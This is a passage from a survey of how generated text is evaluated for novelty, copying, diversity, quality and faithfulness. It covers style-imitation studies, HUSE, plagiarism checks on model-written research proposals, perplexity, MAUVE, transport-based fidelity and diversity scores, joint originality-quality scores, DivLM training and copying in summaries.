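| System | Style similarity | Requested content | BLEU with training passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
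| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| StyleTunedLM, ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |
| EDITORS after ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1 | 39.2 | 45.6 |

In the last two rows, starting with ordinary fine-tuning left style similarity almost unchanged, but the outputs shared far more wording with the training passages and followed the requested plot less closely. Judged by the style score alone, the two versions would look equally good, so overlap should be reported beside it.

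Even so, a style similarity of 55.1 is an imperfect measure of imitation. The classifiers appear to have learned the authors' styles from the same passages as the imitating models, so the problem of the seen reference recurs. Four of the six classifiers also use the EDITORS method, although the other two ranked the systems consistently with them. The BLEU scores lack a baseline, which held-out passages by the same authors could provide. GPT-4 scored 16.5 without fine-tuning on the passages, so some overlap is probably normal.

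### How well models imitate everyday writers

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models imitate 400 ordinary authors of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, received five texts by an author and a summary of a sixth, which they had to write in the author's style. A verifier then judged whether the model's version and the author's real sixth text had the same author. The models were therefore given a summary of the reference text, but not the text itself. Four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

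| Kind of text | Judged same author, five examples | Judged same author, no examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The verifier was probably responding to shared content and the conventions of news writing when it gave the news imitations near-perfect scores, since models that had never seen the author's writing did almost as well (last column). Seeing examples of the author's writing made more difference for emails and blogs, but most of the blog imitations still failed.

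Giving the models more examples, up to ten, hardly helped. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse, reducing the rate for emails from 95% to 81% in a follow-up with three of the models. Wang, Tripto and colleagues suggest that texts on one topic show less of an author's stylistic range. An AI detector classed most of the imitations as machine-written, but it classed more than half of Gemini's emails as human-written.

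Newer models may be better at this. In Jung and An's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol, with eight of a user's comments in its prompt, scored 8.6 points higher against the original comment than the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chrF without the bullets' words. Some of the comments may have been in GPT-6.1 Sol's training data, but it stayed ahead on unmodified chrF when Jung and An left out the 16 comments with long shared passages. The Korean verifier did not distinguish between the two systems. However, that comparison used the original comment as the reference, and with that reference the verifier also did not distinguish the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's output from the user's own writing.

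## How copies fare with human readers, model judges and whole-dataset scores

Human readers can recognise a copy only if they know the original. Otherwise, they will give a copied paragraph about the rating the original deserves, so copying can inflate even human ratings, which evaluators often treat as the most trustworthy measure of quality. Model judges have the same problem, and a set of exact copies can get a perfect score on metrics that compare whole datasets.

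### Human ratings and HUSE

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, explained why more careful readers would not help. Suppose a model only ever returns one sentence, which a person wrote, and a reader must judge whether each sentence came from a person or the model. The reader can do no better than guess, just as with a perfect model, because the reader can't tell from a good sentence what else the model is unable to write. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes the same problem in social chatbots.

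Their solution, HUSE, combines human ratings with the model's own probabilities. The score is twice the error rate of the best possible classifier for sorting an equal mix of sentences into human-written and model-written. It ranges from 0, when the classifier is never wrong, to 1, when the classifier can only guess and is wrong half the time, so higher is better. The best classifier labels a sentence human-written whenever a person is more likely than the model to write it, so it needs only those two probabilities for each sentence.

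The model gives its own probability for each sentence. To estimate the human probability, Hashimoto and colleagues had 20 crowdworkers rate how typical each sentence was and averaged the ratings. On Reddit comments, the average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of each sentence's frequency. A simple classifier then labelled each sentence based on the 16 sentences closest to it in model probability and average rating.

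The same calculation with the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, which measures quality. The diversity measure is HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q. It is low when the model's probabilities reveal a difference that the ratings do not.

The copier from the quiz example returns each of its four questions with probability 1/4. If an evaluator mixes its outputs with new questions by the same quiz writer, readers will find both equally typical, so HUSE-Q is 1. But the copier assigns probability 1/4 to each of its own outputs and 0 to each new question. A classifier given these probabilities makes no mistakes, so HUSE and HUSE-D are both 0.

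Hashimoto and colleagues also tested a real copier. Given the beginning of a story, it found the most similar story in the training set and returned that story's ending.

| Task and system | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) | HUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story endings, neural model | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Story endings, copied from the training set | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Headlines, ordinary sampling | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
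| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Reddit replies, ordinary sampling | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Reddit replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Human readers rated the copier much higher than the neural model, although the copier's HUSE was 0. Its endings still scored only 0.47 for quality, presumably because an ending written for one story often doesn't suit another.

Lowering the sampling temperature had a similar effect without any copying. Readers could hardly distinguish the resulting headlines from human ones, but the model stopped producing less predictable wording. For example, it was extremely unlikely to write "NFL's Bills shake up front office", though crowdworkers found that headline as typical as the model's plainer version.

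Detecting copies with HUSE requires the model's probabilities, which companies often don't disclose. Occasional copying also barely lowers the score. If a model copied 2% of its outputs and otherwise wrote exactly as people do, its HUSE would be at least 0.98.

### Experts who search for the source

Experts find copies when they look for them. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts who did not suspect plagiarism rated model-written research proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that model-written research was plagiarised and to search for the sources. They examined 50 documents, of which 36 were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using Si and colleagues' method and 14 were examples published in earlier studies.

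The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the suspected sources' authors to check. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The figure was 36% when it included claims that Gupta and Pruthi could not verify because they could not reach the authors. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

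One of the confirmed cases was a proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example. The earlier reviewers had not noticed that its method was the same as a 2023 paper's, described in new terms such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix".

The 24% has no baseline, because the experts did not search for the sources of any human-written proposals, some of which would probably have failed too. Telling experts to expect plagiarism may also have made them too suspicious. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by at least two points, and the confirmed figures already include those corrections. It is also unclear whether the copied ideas came from the prompt, the training data or both, because the system retrieves related papers before it proposes anything.

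### Readers who prefer fine-tuned models

If readers prefer the outputs of a model fine-tuned on an author's books, the model may be copying the author's sentences. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) took steps to prevent such copying in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated passages by 50 well-known authors in up to 450 words, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All received the same prompt, with 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style and a summary of the passage to write.

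For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate. Then 28 of the trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by the model, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the model's text.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
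| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than percentages do. For trained writers judging style, the ratio after fine-tuning is 8.16. This is the odds of choosing the model's text (74 to 26) divided by the odds of choosing the human text (26 to 74), so it corresponds to a preference of about three to one. The percentages for the prompted models come from converting the paper's odds ratios in the same way.

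Word-for-word copying is unlikely to explain the change. The researchers regenerated any output that repeated wording from the author's original passage, and checked by hand that no such repetition remained. The final outputs had ROUGE-L scores of 0.16 to 0.23 with the originals. Some of this overlap came from the summaries, which the human writers also had. The phrase "murder, theft, and cruelty" appears in a passage by Colson Whitehead, in the fine-tuned model's version and in one of the human imitations.

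This screening was necessary because fine-tuned models can reproduce long passages of copyrighted books word for word, as Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. But because readers never saw the rejected outputs, the study cannot show how much copying would have raised the ratings. The screening also does not rule out looser borrowing, such as rewording an image from another of the author's books.

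A more likely explanation is that fine-tuning removed habits that readers associate with AI. One detector identified 97% of the prompted models' texts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned model's. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between a high detector score and a lower preference among the trained writers. After fine-tuning, they accounted for almost none of it.

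The comparison also favoured the fine-tuned model in some ways, because Chakrabarty and colleagues regenerated outputs that left out requested content and had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward phrases. The study used only 30 fine-tuned outputs, each paired with three human texts, and the general readers agreed with one another very little. If the same readers had also compared the author's real passage, without being told its source, the study would have shown how highly they rated an exact copy.

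### Imitated style without copied text

A model can also earn high ratings by imitating a style, even when it gets the content wrong. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

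This training did not make the models more accurate on factual questions. On one test, the larger LLaMA model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. But the models' answers became more like ChatGPT's in style. When ChatGPT used a list, the imitation model also used one 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. GPT-4 classed 98% of the imitation model's answers as authoritative in tone, up from 57%.

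Gudibande and colleagues measured how many words an answer shared with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. Training a model to imitate ChatGPT raised its score from 19.5 to 42.5. A second answer from ChatGPT was closer still, at 49.2, which suggests that the model had learned ChatGPT's general manner rather than its exact responses.

The comparison doesn't directly test whether the model repeated its training answers. But the researchers had removed any test prompt that scored above 20% BLEU against a training example, so a memorised answer would seldom have suited the question. These outputs would therefore probably have scored well on novelty. Their problem was accuracy, and measuring that requires a separate test with known answers.

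### Model judges

GPT-4 showed the same trends as the crowdworkers when it compared the answers, though it favoured ChatGPT slightly more. A confident style may therefore sway a model judge as easily as it sways a person without expert knowledge.

A judge's ability to detect copying depends largely on having the source. Gupta and Pruthi tested this by having GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Two judges then tried to detect the plagiarism in three ways: with the original paper provided, by searching an academic database, and from memory.

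| Judge | Given the source | With a search | From memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% | 32.7% |

Finding the source was harder than recognising the resemblance. GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the proposals. On a smaller set of 36, the plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar detected none.

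All 480 proposals were plagiarised, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a judge that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%. Real cases may also be harder to detect, because each disguised proposal in the test came from a single paper. The system that produced the 36 new proposals already included a search-based check of this kind, which typically discards only about 1% of proposals.

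Giving a judge the source helps it detect copying, but giving it the author's texts as a guide to style can bias it toward imitations. In the SeenRef experiment, judges chose the imitation more often when the texts they saw were the ones the imitating model had trained on.

These results do not show whether model judges give higher ratings to texts they have memorized. An evaluator could test this with an open model whose training data are public. The model would rate human-written texts from its training data and similar texts that were not in it, without being told which were which. If the two groups matched in source, date and quality, consistently higher ratings for the training texts would be evidence that familiarity raises the model's ratings.

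### Perplexity

Perplexity favours memorised text by definition, because it falls as the scoring model gives each word a higher probability. If the model gives each word of a memorised sentence a probability of 0.9, the sentence has a perplexity of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. An equally good new sentence whose words each have a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5, so the memorised sentence is scored as far more fluent. The effect depends on what the scoring model has memorised, so it can occur even if a different model wrote the outputs.

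Perplexity can also measure how well the model under test predicts held-out human text, and then copying is a disadvantage. A system that can only return its training sentences gives every new sentence a probability of 0, so its perplexity is infinite. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that this is too strict as a measure of quality, since an otherwise perfect model would also have infinite perplexity if it were unable to produce one test sentence.

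Researchers sometimes measure diversity and fluency on different versions of a system. They compute perplexity from the model's full probability distribution but show human raters only its most likely outputs. The system then seems both diverse and fluent, although neither version has both qualities.

### MAUVE, precision and recall

Other scores compare the whole set of outputs with a set of reference texts. MAUVE (2021) clusters the embeddings of both sets together and compares the share of each set that falls in each cluster. Its score ranges from 0 to 1 and is lower when the model produces some kinds of text too often or some kinds of human text too rarely. If 60% of the references are about geography and 40% about history, a set of outputs that copies each reference once has the same split and scores 1.

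Precision and recall separate the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of outputs that fall within the references' region of the embedding space. Recall is the share of references that fall within the outputs' region. Evaluators can estimate a set's region by drawing a circle around each of its texts, just large enough to reach a near neighbour in the same set, such as the third closest. A copy and its source lie at the same point, which is the centre of both their circles, so a set of outputs that copies every reference has perfect precision and recall.

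By definition, these two scores ignore how often each kind of text occurs. Suppose half of the references are about geography and half about history, while 99% of the outputs are about geography. If the remaining 1% cover the history region, recall is still perfect. In practice, the estimated regions shift somewhat when the balance of topics changes.

### Fidelity and diversity as transport

In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) proposed two scores that account for this balance. Fidelity measures how close the outputs are to the references, and diversity measures how evenly the outputs cover them.

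Like the content-realism score for social workers' prompts, both use a transport distance, known to mathematicians as the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each output as a pile of earth and each reference as a hole, with exactly enough earth to fill the holes. The transport distance W is the average distance the earth travels under the most efficient plan that fills every hole. A second distance, N, is what the average would be if each pile simply went to the nearest hole, even if some holes overflowed and others stayed empty. The scores are:

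Fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

Diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

Dividing by κ, the average distance between two randomly drawn references, puts different datasets on a comparable scale. The scores multiply to exp(−W/κ), so together they account for the whole transport distance.

If the outputs are one exact copy of each reference, no earth has to move, so W and N are both 0. Both scores are exp(0), or 1, the highest possible value. New texts could reach 1 on both scores only if their embeddings were identical to those of the references, in the same proportions.

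The table shows four pairs of outputs, with embeddings simplified to positions on a line. The two references are at 0 and 10, and κ is 5 because two random draws pick the same reference half the time.

| Positions of the outputs | N | W | Fidelity | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 10 (a copy of each reference) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 (two copies of one reference) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.37 |
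| 1 and 9 (new texts near both references) | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 (new texts near one reference) | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

The diversity score correctly penalises outputs that all resemble one reference. But the set of copies still scores higher than the new texts at 1 and 9, which a user would usually want.

### Tests on topics and maths problems

Wang and colleagues first tested the scores on Wikipedia articles and scientific papers with known topics. They made ten collections of ten topics each. To keep copies out of the comparison, they used half of the text on each topic as the reference and drew the outputs from the other half. As they added topics to the outputs one at a time, diversity rose in all ten collections, by 0.013 to 0.025 per topic on average. Fidelity changed significantly in only two collections, and the changes were small.

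They then replaced the reference topics one by one with unrelated ones, such as swapping computer science for physics, philosophy and art. Fidelity fell by a little under 0.01 per topic, or about 0.1 for all ten. The score therefore falls as it should, but a small difference in fidelity can reflect a large change in subject matter.

The second experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite seed problems with new names and situations to make seven datasets of about the same size. The least diverse had about seven seeds with 999 rewrites each, while the most diverse used 10% of the GSM8K training problems with nine rewrites each. For the reference, they rewrote every training problem once, so that the synthetic style would not affect the comparison.

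They then trained a small Llama model on each dataset and tested it on unseen GSM8K problems. The diversity score had a correlation of 0.973 with the model's accuracy. Fidelity had a correlation of −0.670, which was not statistically significant. A developer could have used the diversity score to predict which datasets would be more useful before training on them.

This is strong evidence for these seven datasets, but they differed mainly in the number of seeds, so any measure that rose steadily with that number would have ranked them in the same order. Datasets that vary in other ways, such as difficulty or the number of errors, would be a harder test.

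A copy's perfect score can correctly indicate good training data here. The model trained on the reference set was more accurate than one trained on the original GSM8K problems, so an exact copy of the reference set would also train a model well. But the copy would add nothing for a developer who already had the reference set, and the two scores cannot measure this.

### What to add to each score

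Held-out references correct style scores, but they are not enough for whole-dataset scores. If a model copies the exam questions it was given, the copies will no longer score a perfect 1 against the teacher's held-out questions. But they will still score as well as human writing should, because they are real questions from the same source.

The teacher can instead score the outputs against both sets, as SeenRef does for style. Copies will score much higher against the examples than against the other set, but a few can still go unnoticed. For example, if N is half of κ, fidelity is 0.61, and turning 5% of the outputs into exact copies raises it only to about 0.62. The near-duplicate count with the swap test is better suited to finding a few copies.

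| Score | What a copy gets | What to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human ratings | About the same rating as the original | A search for the closest earlier texts, and some real examples among the rated texts as a copy baseline |
| Model judge | Often the same, unless the judge has the source | The closest earlier texts in the prompt, and independent pairs to measure false alarms |
| Perplexity of the outputs | A very low value if the scoring model has memorised the text | Overlap with earlier texts, and the perplexity of held-out human text |
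| MAUVE, precision and recall, fidelity and diversity | Full marks against the copied set, and human-level marks against held-out text | Scores against both sets, and a near-duplicate count |

The search for copies should start with the conditioning examples, because the evaluator has all of them. Copies from the training data are harder to rule out, since even a judge with a search tool missed a third to a half of the disguised papers.

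## Balancing diversity, novelty, quality and faithfulness

None of these scores is worth maximising by itself. In the quiz example, random words were diverse and novel, and copies were fluent and matched the style of the examples, but neither was useful to the teacher. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) makes a similar point about sampling temperature, that creativity can't be only randomness because noise would then be the most interesting thing anyone could create.

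The right balance depends on the task. A teacher who asks for 20 new questions can tolerate a few bad ones, because they are easy to delete. A hospital that summarises patients' records needs accuracy far more than original wording.

### Reading two scores together

The simplest way to compare systems on two scores is to plot one score against the other, for example with novelty on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis. A system that copies good examples appears at the top left, and one that produces random words appears at the bottom right. A system that is both higher and further right than another is better on both scores.

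For example, system A might score 0.4 for novelty and 0.8 for quality, B 0.6 for both, and C 0.3 for novelty and 0.7 for quality. A beats C on both scores, so there is no reason to choose C. A has higher quality and B has higher novelty, so the choice between them depends on how much quality the user would give up for novelty. A and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both scores.

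A single point can be misleading because the same model can produce many. Raising the temperature usually increases novelty, which moves the point right, and eventually lowers quality, which moves it down. It is fairer to run each model at several temperatures, join its points into a curve, and compare the curves. If one model's curve is above the other's everywhere, that model has better quality at every level of novelty. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how much novelty the user wants.

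### A joint score for originality and quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, combined two such scores into one. Originality is the share of an output's n-grams that do not occur in the model's training data. Quality is a model judge's rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They call the harmonic mean of the two "novelty", although it includes quality:

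Joint score = 2 × quality × originality / (quality + originality)

Under the harmonic mean, an output with a quality of 0.9 and an originality of 0.1 gets 2 × 0.09 / 1.0, or 0.18, while an output with 0.6 on both measures gets 0.6. An ordinary average would give them 0.5 and 0.6. It would also give 0.5 to a perfect copy, with a quality of 1 and an originality of 0. The harmonic mean gives the copy 0, as it does in BERT-iBLEU.

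The researchers tested models from the OLMo, OLMo-2 and Pythia families on three tasks. In the first, the model continues a simple children's story from its opening line. In the second, it writes one line of poetry following an instruction, such as to end with a given word. In the third, it solves a practical problem using only a few listed objects.

Text from some of the base models had a lower joint score than human-written text from the internet. Padmakumar and colleagues report that larger OLMo models, in a range from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, scored higher, as did post-trained models, in both cases because the text was of higher quality. Switching from OLMo 7B to OLMo-2 7B also raised the joint score, but because the text was more original. Changing the prompt had a much smaller effect and often made the text more original but lower in quality.

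This paper revises *Beyond Memorization*, the April 2025 version, covering more models and using better quality judgments. The revision attributes the gain from post-training to quality, so the first version's figures are weaker evidence that post-training also makes wording more original.

The first version's figures still show how the joint score works. These are for 5-grams.

| Source of the text | Originality | Quality | Joint score |
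| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poetry, OLMo 7B base | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Poetry, OLMo 7B post-trained | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Poetry, reference lines | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Puzzles, OLMo 7B base | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Puzzles, OLMo 7B post-trained | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Puzzles, reference solutions | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The post-trained model scored higher than the base model on both originality and quality, for puzzles and for poetry. The reference solutions to the puzzles scored higher than both models on both measures. For poetry, the post-trained model's lines were far more original than the reference lines and nearly as good.

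The joint scores are lower than the harmonic means of the other two columns because Padmakumar and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each output and then averaged the results, as in sentence-level aggregation for style transfer. For the reference lines, the harmonic mean of 0.36 and 0.63 is 0.46, but the joint score is only 0.36.

### Temperature and prompts

The first version also tested ways to make a finished model more original. Raising OLMo 7B's temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 kept increasing originality, but the joint score rose at first and then fell as text quality collapsed. The best temperature differed between tasks, so developers have to find it by trial and error.

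Another method was to choose more novel examples for the prompt. The researchers scored 1,000 examples for each task and showed the base model five from the top tenth. Compared with random examples, these raised the joint score for 5-grams by 0.05 for poetry and 0.03 for puzzles, with slightly higher quality in both, but had little effect on stories. Post-training had raised the joint score by 0.34 for poetry and 0.13 for puzzles.

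Part of this gain could come from copying. The examples chosen for the prompt contain many n-grams missing from the training data, so a model that repeated phrases from them would score as more original. An evaluator who tries this method should therefore also compare the outputs with those examples.

The researchers tried "denial prompting" on the post-trained model. GPT-4o lists the main ideas in the model's answer, and the model has to answer again without using them. After three rounds, story quality fell from 0.85 to 0.74, while the share of unseen 6-grams rose from 0.68 to 0.73. The joint score for 5-grams rose by only 0.011. On the puzzles, quality fell from 0.62 to 0.56 with no gain in unseen 6-grams, perhaps because the model had already used the few solutions that work.

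### What the joint score hides

Very different outputs can have the same harmonic mean of quality and originality. A well-written story made mostly of familiar phrases, with a quality of 0.9 and an originality of 0.3, scores 0.45. A strange, barely readable story with a quality of 0.3 and an originality of 0.9 gets the same score. Readers need to see quality and originality alongside the harmonic mean to know which kind of output to expect.

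The result can also depend on the length of the n-grams. In the first version, the post-trained OLMo 7B's stories beat the reference stories by 0.058 for 4-grams and 0.044 for 5-grams, but not for 6-grams. The reference stories are also a poor human baseline, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them.

The joint score also has two weaknesses of n-gram novelty. It misses paraphrases, as *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* points out, and it rewards unusual expressions that the expert writers recruited by Saakyan and colleagues mostly did not find creative. The quality ratings are only moderately reliable, since GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.53 to 0.62 in the first version.

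Finally, the joint score says nothing about diversity, because it rates each output separately.

### Counting distinct outputs that are good enough

When the goal is a varied set of outputs, the evaluator can set a minimum quality and count the different outputs that reach it. This is safer than combining separate averages for quality and diversity. For example, suppose two quiz writers each produce ten questions.

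| Set of ten questions | Share that are good | Share that are distinct | Harmonic mean | Distinct good questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One good question five times, five different bad ones | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Five different good questions, one bad one five times | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 5 |

The averages are identical, but the second set is five times as useful to a teacher. In the first set, all the variety is among the bad questions. The study of generated programming exercises avoided this problem by counting distinct exercises only among the usable ones.

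The count can also include novelty. The teacher would accept a question only if it is clear and correct, is not a near-copy of an example, and differs from the questions already accepted. A result such as "14 usable new questions out of 50" is easy to interpret.

The count has the drawback of depending on the evaluator's quality cut-off. An excellent question and one that barely passes both count as 1, and a slightly stricter judge could change the ranking of two systems. Reporting the count at two or three cut-offs would show whether the ranking changes. The joint score has no cut-off, so it is more useful when small differences in quality matter.

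### Training for quality and diversity together

Developers can build the same rule into training. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to write more varied stories. Their method, DivLM, first trains the base model, which cannot yet follow instructions, on 18 million tokens of fiction. To give it that ability, they then add 60% of the difference between the original instruction-following model and its base.

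Raising that percentage made the stories more reliable but less varied. At 40% or less, the model's quality did not stay high enough for the next stage, and at 100% the model had little room left to become more diverse.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes ten stories for each prompt, and each story receives a quality reward if it follows the prompt, is complete, and contains no commentary about the writing. A model judge also identifies each story's genre, style, tone and named characters or places. The diversity reward is higher when the ten stories are spread evenly across genres, styles and tones and share few names.

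A story receives the diversity reward only if it passes at least two of the three quality checks, because otherwise the model could earn rewards for varied nonsense. A story that passes two checks and has a diversity reward of 0.7 gets 0.67 + 0.7, or 1.37, before a penalty for changes in length. One that passes a single check gets 0.33, however unusual it is.

The table compares the Llama version with the original model and two rival training methods, DQO and DDPO. The first three columns are automatic scores from 0 to 1. The last two are average human ratings from 1 to 5. Three people rated each set of five stories, using 30 prompts.

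| Model | Quality | Diversity | Embedding distance | Human rating, quality | Human rating, diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.125 | not rated | not rated |
| DQO | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.135 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.236 | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.226 | 4.02 | 3.87 |

DivLM improved diversity without losing quality, at least on these measures. A dull story can still do well on the automatic quality score by following the prompt and reaching an ending. The automatic diversity score also favours DivLM, because DivLM was trained to improve it. The human ratings are therefore better evidence, though they do not include the original Llama. Human-written stories for the same prompts had an average embedding distance of 0.297, so DivLM's stories were still more alike than people's.

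DDPO had the largest embedding distance of the four models, but raters found its stories only slightly more diverse than DQO's. DivLM led DDPO in diversity by 10.5% on the automatic score and by 31% in the human ratings. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people are reluctant to call a set of poor stories diverse.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Only 1.7% of DDPO's stories were complete in the automatic test, and stories without endings give readers fewer differences to notice. A direct test would be to show raters the same varied plots in good and bad prose. If quality does affect the ratings, human diversity scores partly measure quality, and combining them with a separate quality score would count quality twice.

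The researchers also tried rewarding embedding distance instead of variety in genre, style, tone and names. The distance rose to 0.230, slightly above DivLM's, but the diversity score reached only 0.49, and style varied less than in the original Llama's outputs. Rewarding one kind of diversity therefore did not reliably improve the others.

None of these rewards measures novelty, so a developer using this method would also need to compare the stories with the fiction from the first stage of training.

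### Copying and accuracy in summaries

Faithfulness needs separate treatment because copying can improve it. When a model summarises a document or answers a question from one, repeating the document's words is often the safest way to avoid mistakes, because any rewording could change the meaning.

Two measures from *Newsroom*, a 2018 collection of news summaries by Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, describe how much a summary copies. A program works through the summary from left to right and finds the longest run of words at each point that also occurs in the document. Extractive coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to such runs, including runs of one word. Extractive density also reflects the length of the runs:

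Density = (1 / number of words in the summary) × Σ (length of run)²

Take the document "The council voted to close the library, and the mayor voted to keep the school."

| Summary | Coverage | Density | Accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The council voted to close the library | 7/7 = 1 | 49/7 = 7 | Yes |
| The mayor voted to close the library | 7/7 = 1 | (16 + 9)/7 = 3.6 | No |
| Councillors decided the library should shut | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Yes |

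The second summary contains only words from the document, but it joins "the mayor voted to" and "close the library" into a false statement. Coverage does not detect this error, while the lower density shows that the summary combines separate pieces. Neither measure can establish accuracy, since the third summary is accurate but copies little.

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) reported that, among summaries from earlier models, those sharing fewer words with the document were more likely to contain unsupported statements. A system could therefore raise its accuracy score by copying more, without getting better at summarising.

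Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Faithful or Extractive?* by producing control summaries with different amounts of copying and plotting their accuracy at each level. A new system improves on the controls only if it is more accurate than they are at the same level of copying. Suppose the controls are 95% accurate at a coverage (the share of summary words taken from the source) of 0.9, and 80% accurate at 0.6. A system that is 90% accurate at 0.9 is then below the curve, while one that is 85% accurate at 0.6 is above it. In the paper, an ordinary summariser and a method designed to improve accuracy both fell below the curve. A system that chose among several candidate summaries did better than the controls, so some of the trade-off between accuracy and less copying was avoidable.

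More recent work uses copying deliberately. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) found that answers that copied more from retrieved documents contained fewer unsupported statements. A model then trained to prefer answers with more copying kept to the document better than the other methods tested.

The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because when one sentence of the document answers a question, the question is easy to answer both correctly and by copying. The training result is stronger evidence. However, some test documents contained deliberately false information, so a high score means that the answer agreed with the document, even if the document was wrong.

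### When copying is the right thing to do

Some texts have to match their source exactly. Changing a word inside quotation marks produces a misquotation. Replacing "shall" with "may" in a contract can turn a duty into a permission. A program will break if it calls an existing function by a new name.

For such tasks, the evaluator can mark the passages that should match, check them word for word, and leave them out of the novelty score so that correct quotations don't count as copying. The rest of the text needs its own checks, because an exact quotation can still mislead out of context, and copying a whole function from someone else's code may violate the code's licence.

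The conflict between novelty and faithfulness often disappears once the evaluator specifies which text the output should resemble. Suppose a hospital gives a model three old discharge letters as examples and a new patient's notes as the source. Copying "5 mg once a day" from the notes is faithful, but copying it from another patient's letter could be dangerous. A single overlap score for the whole prompt would not distinguish these cases, so the evaluator should score overlap with the notes and with the examples separately. High overlap with the notes is usually harmless, while details that appear only in the old letters should not appear in the new one.

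The same division works for imitating a person's style. The output should keep the facts in the request and the person's general writing habits, but not repeat sentences from the earlier texts, except for stock phrases the person uses everywhere.

### Ways to reduce copying

*SciMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to reduce copying through training, is a system that suggests research ideas from a description of a scientific problem. Models trained for this task tended to repeat phrases from the description as if they were ideas. The researchers therefore trained the model to prefer the idea in the real paper over such phrases. The system also compared each idea with earlier papers and revised it if it was too similar. The ideas improved, but they still had much less technical depth than those in real papers.

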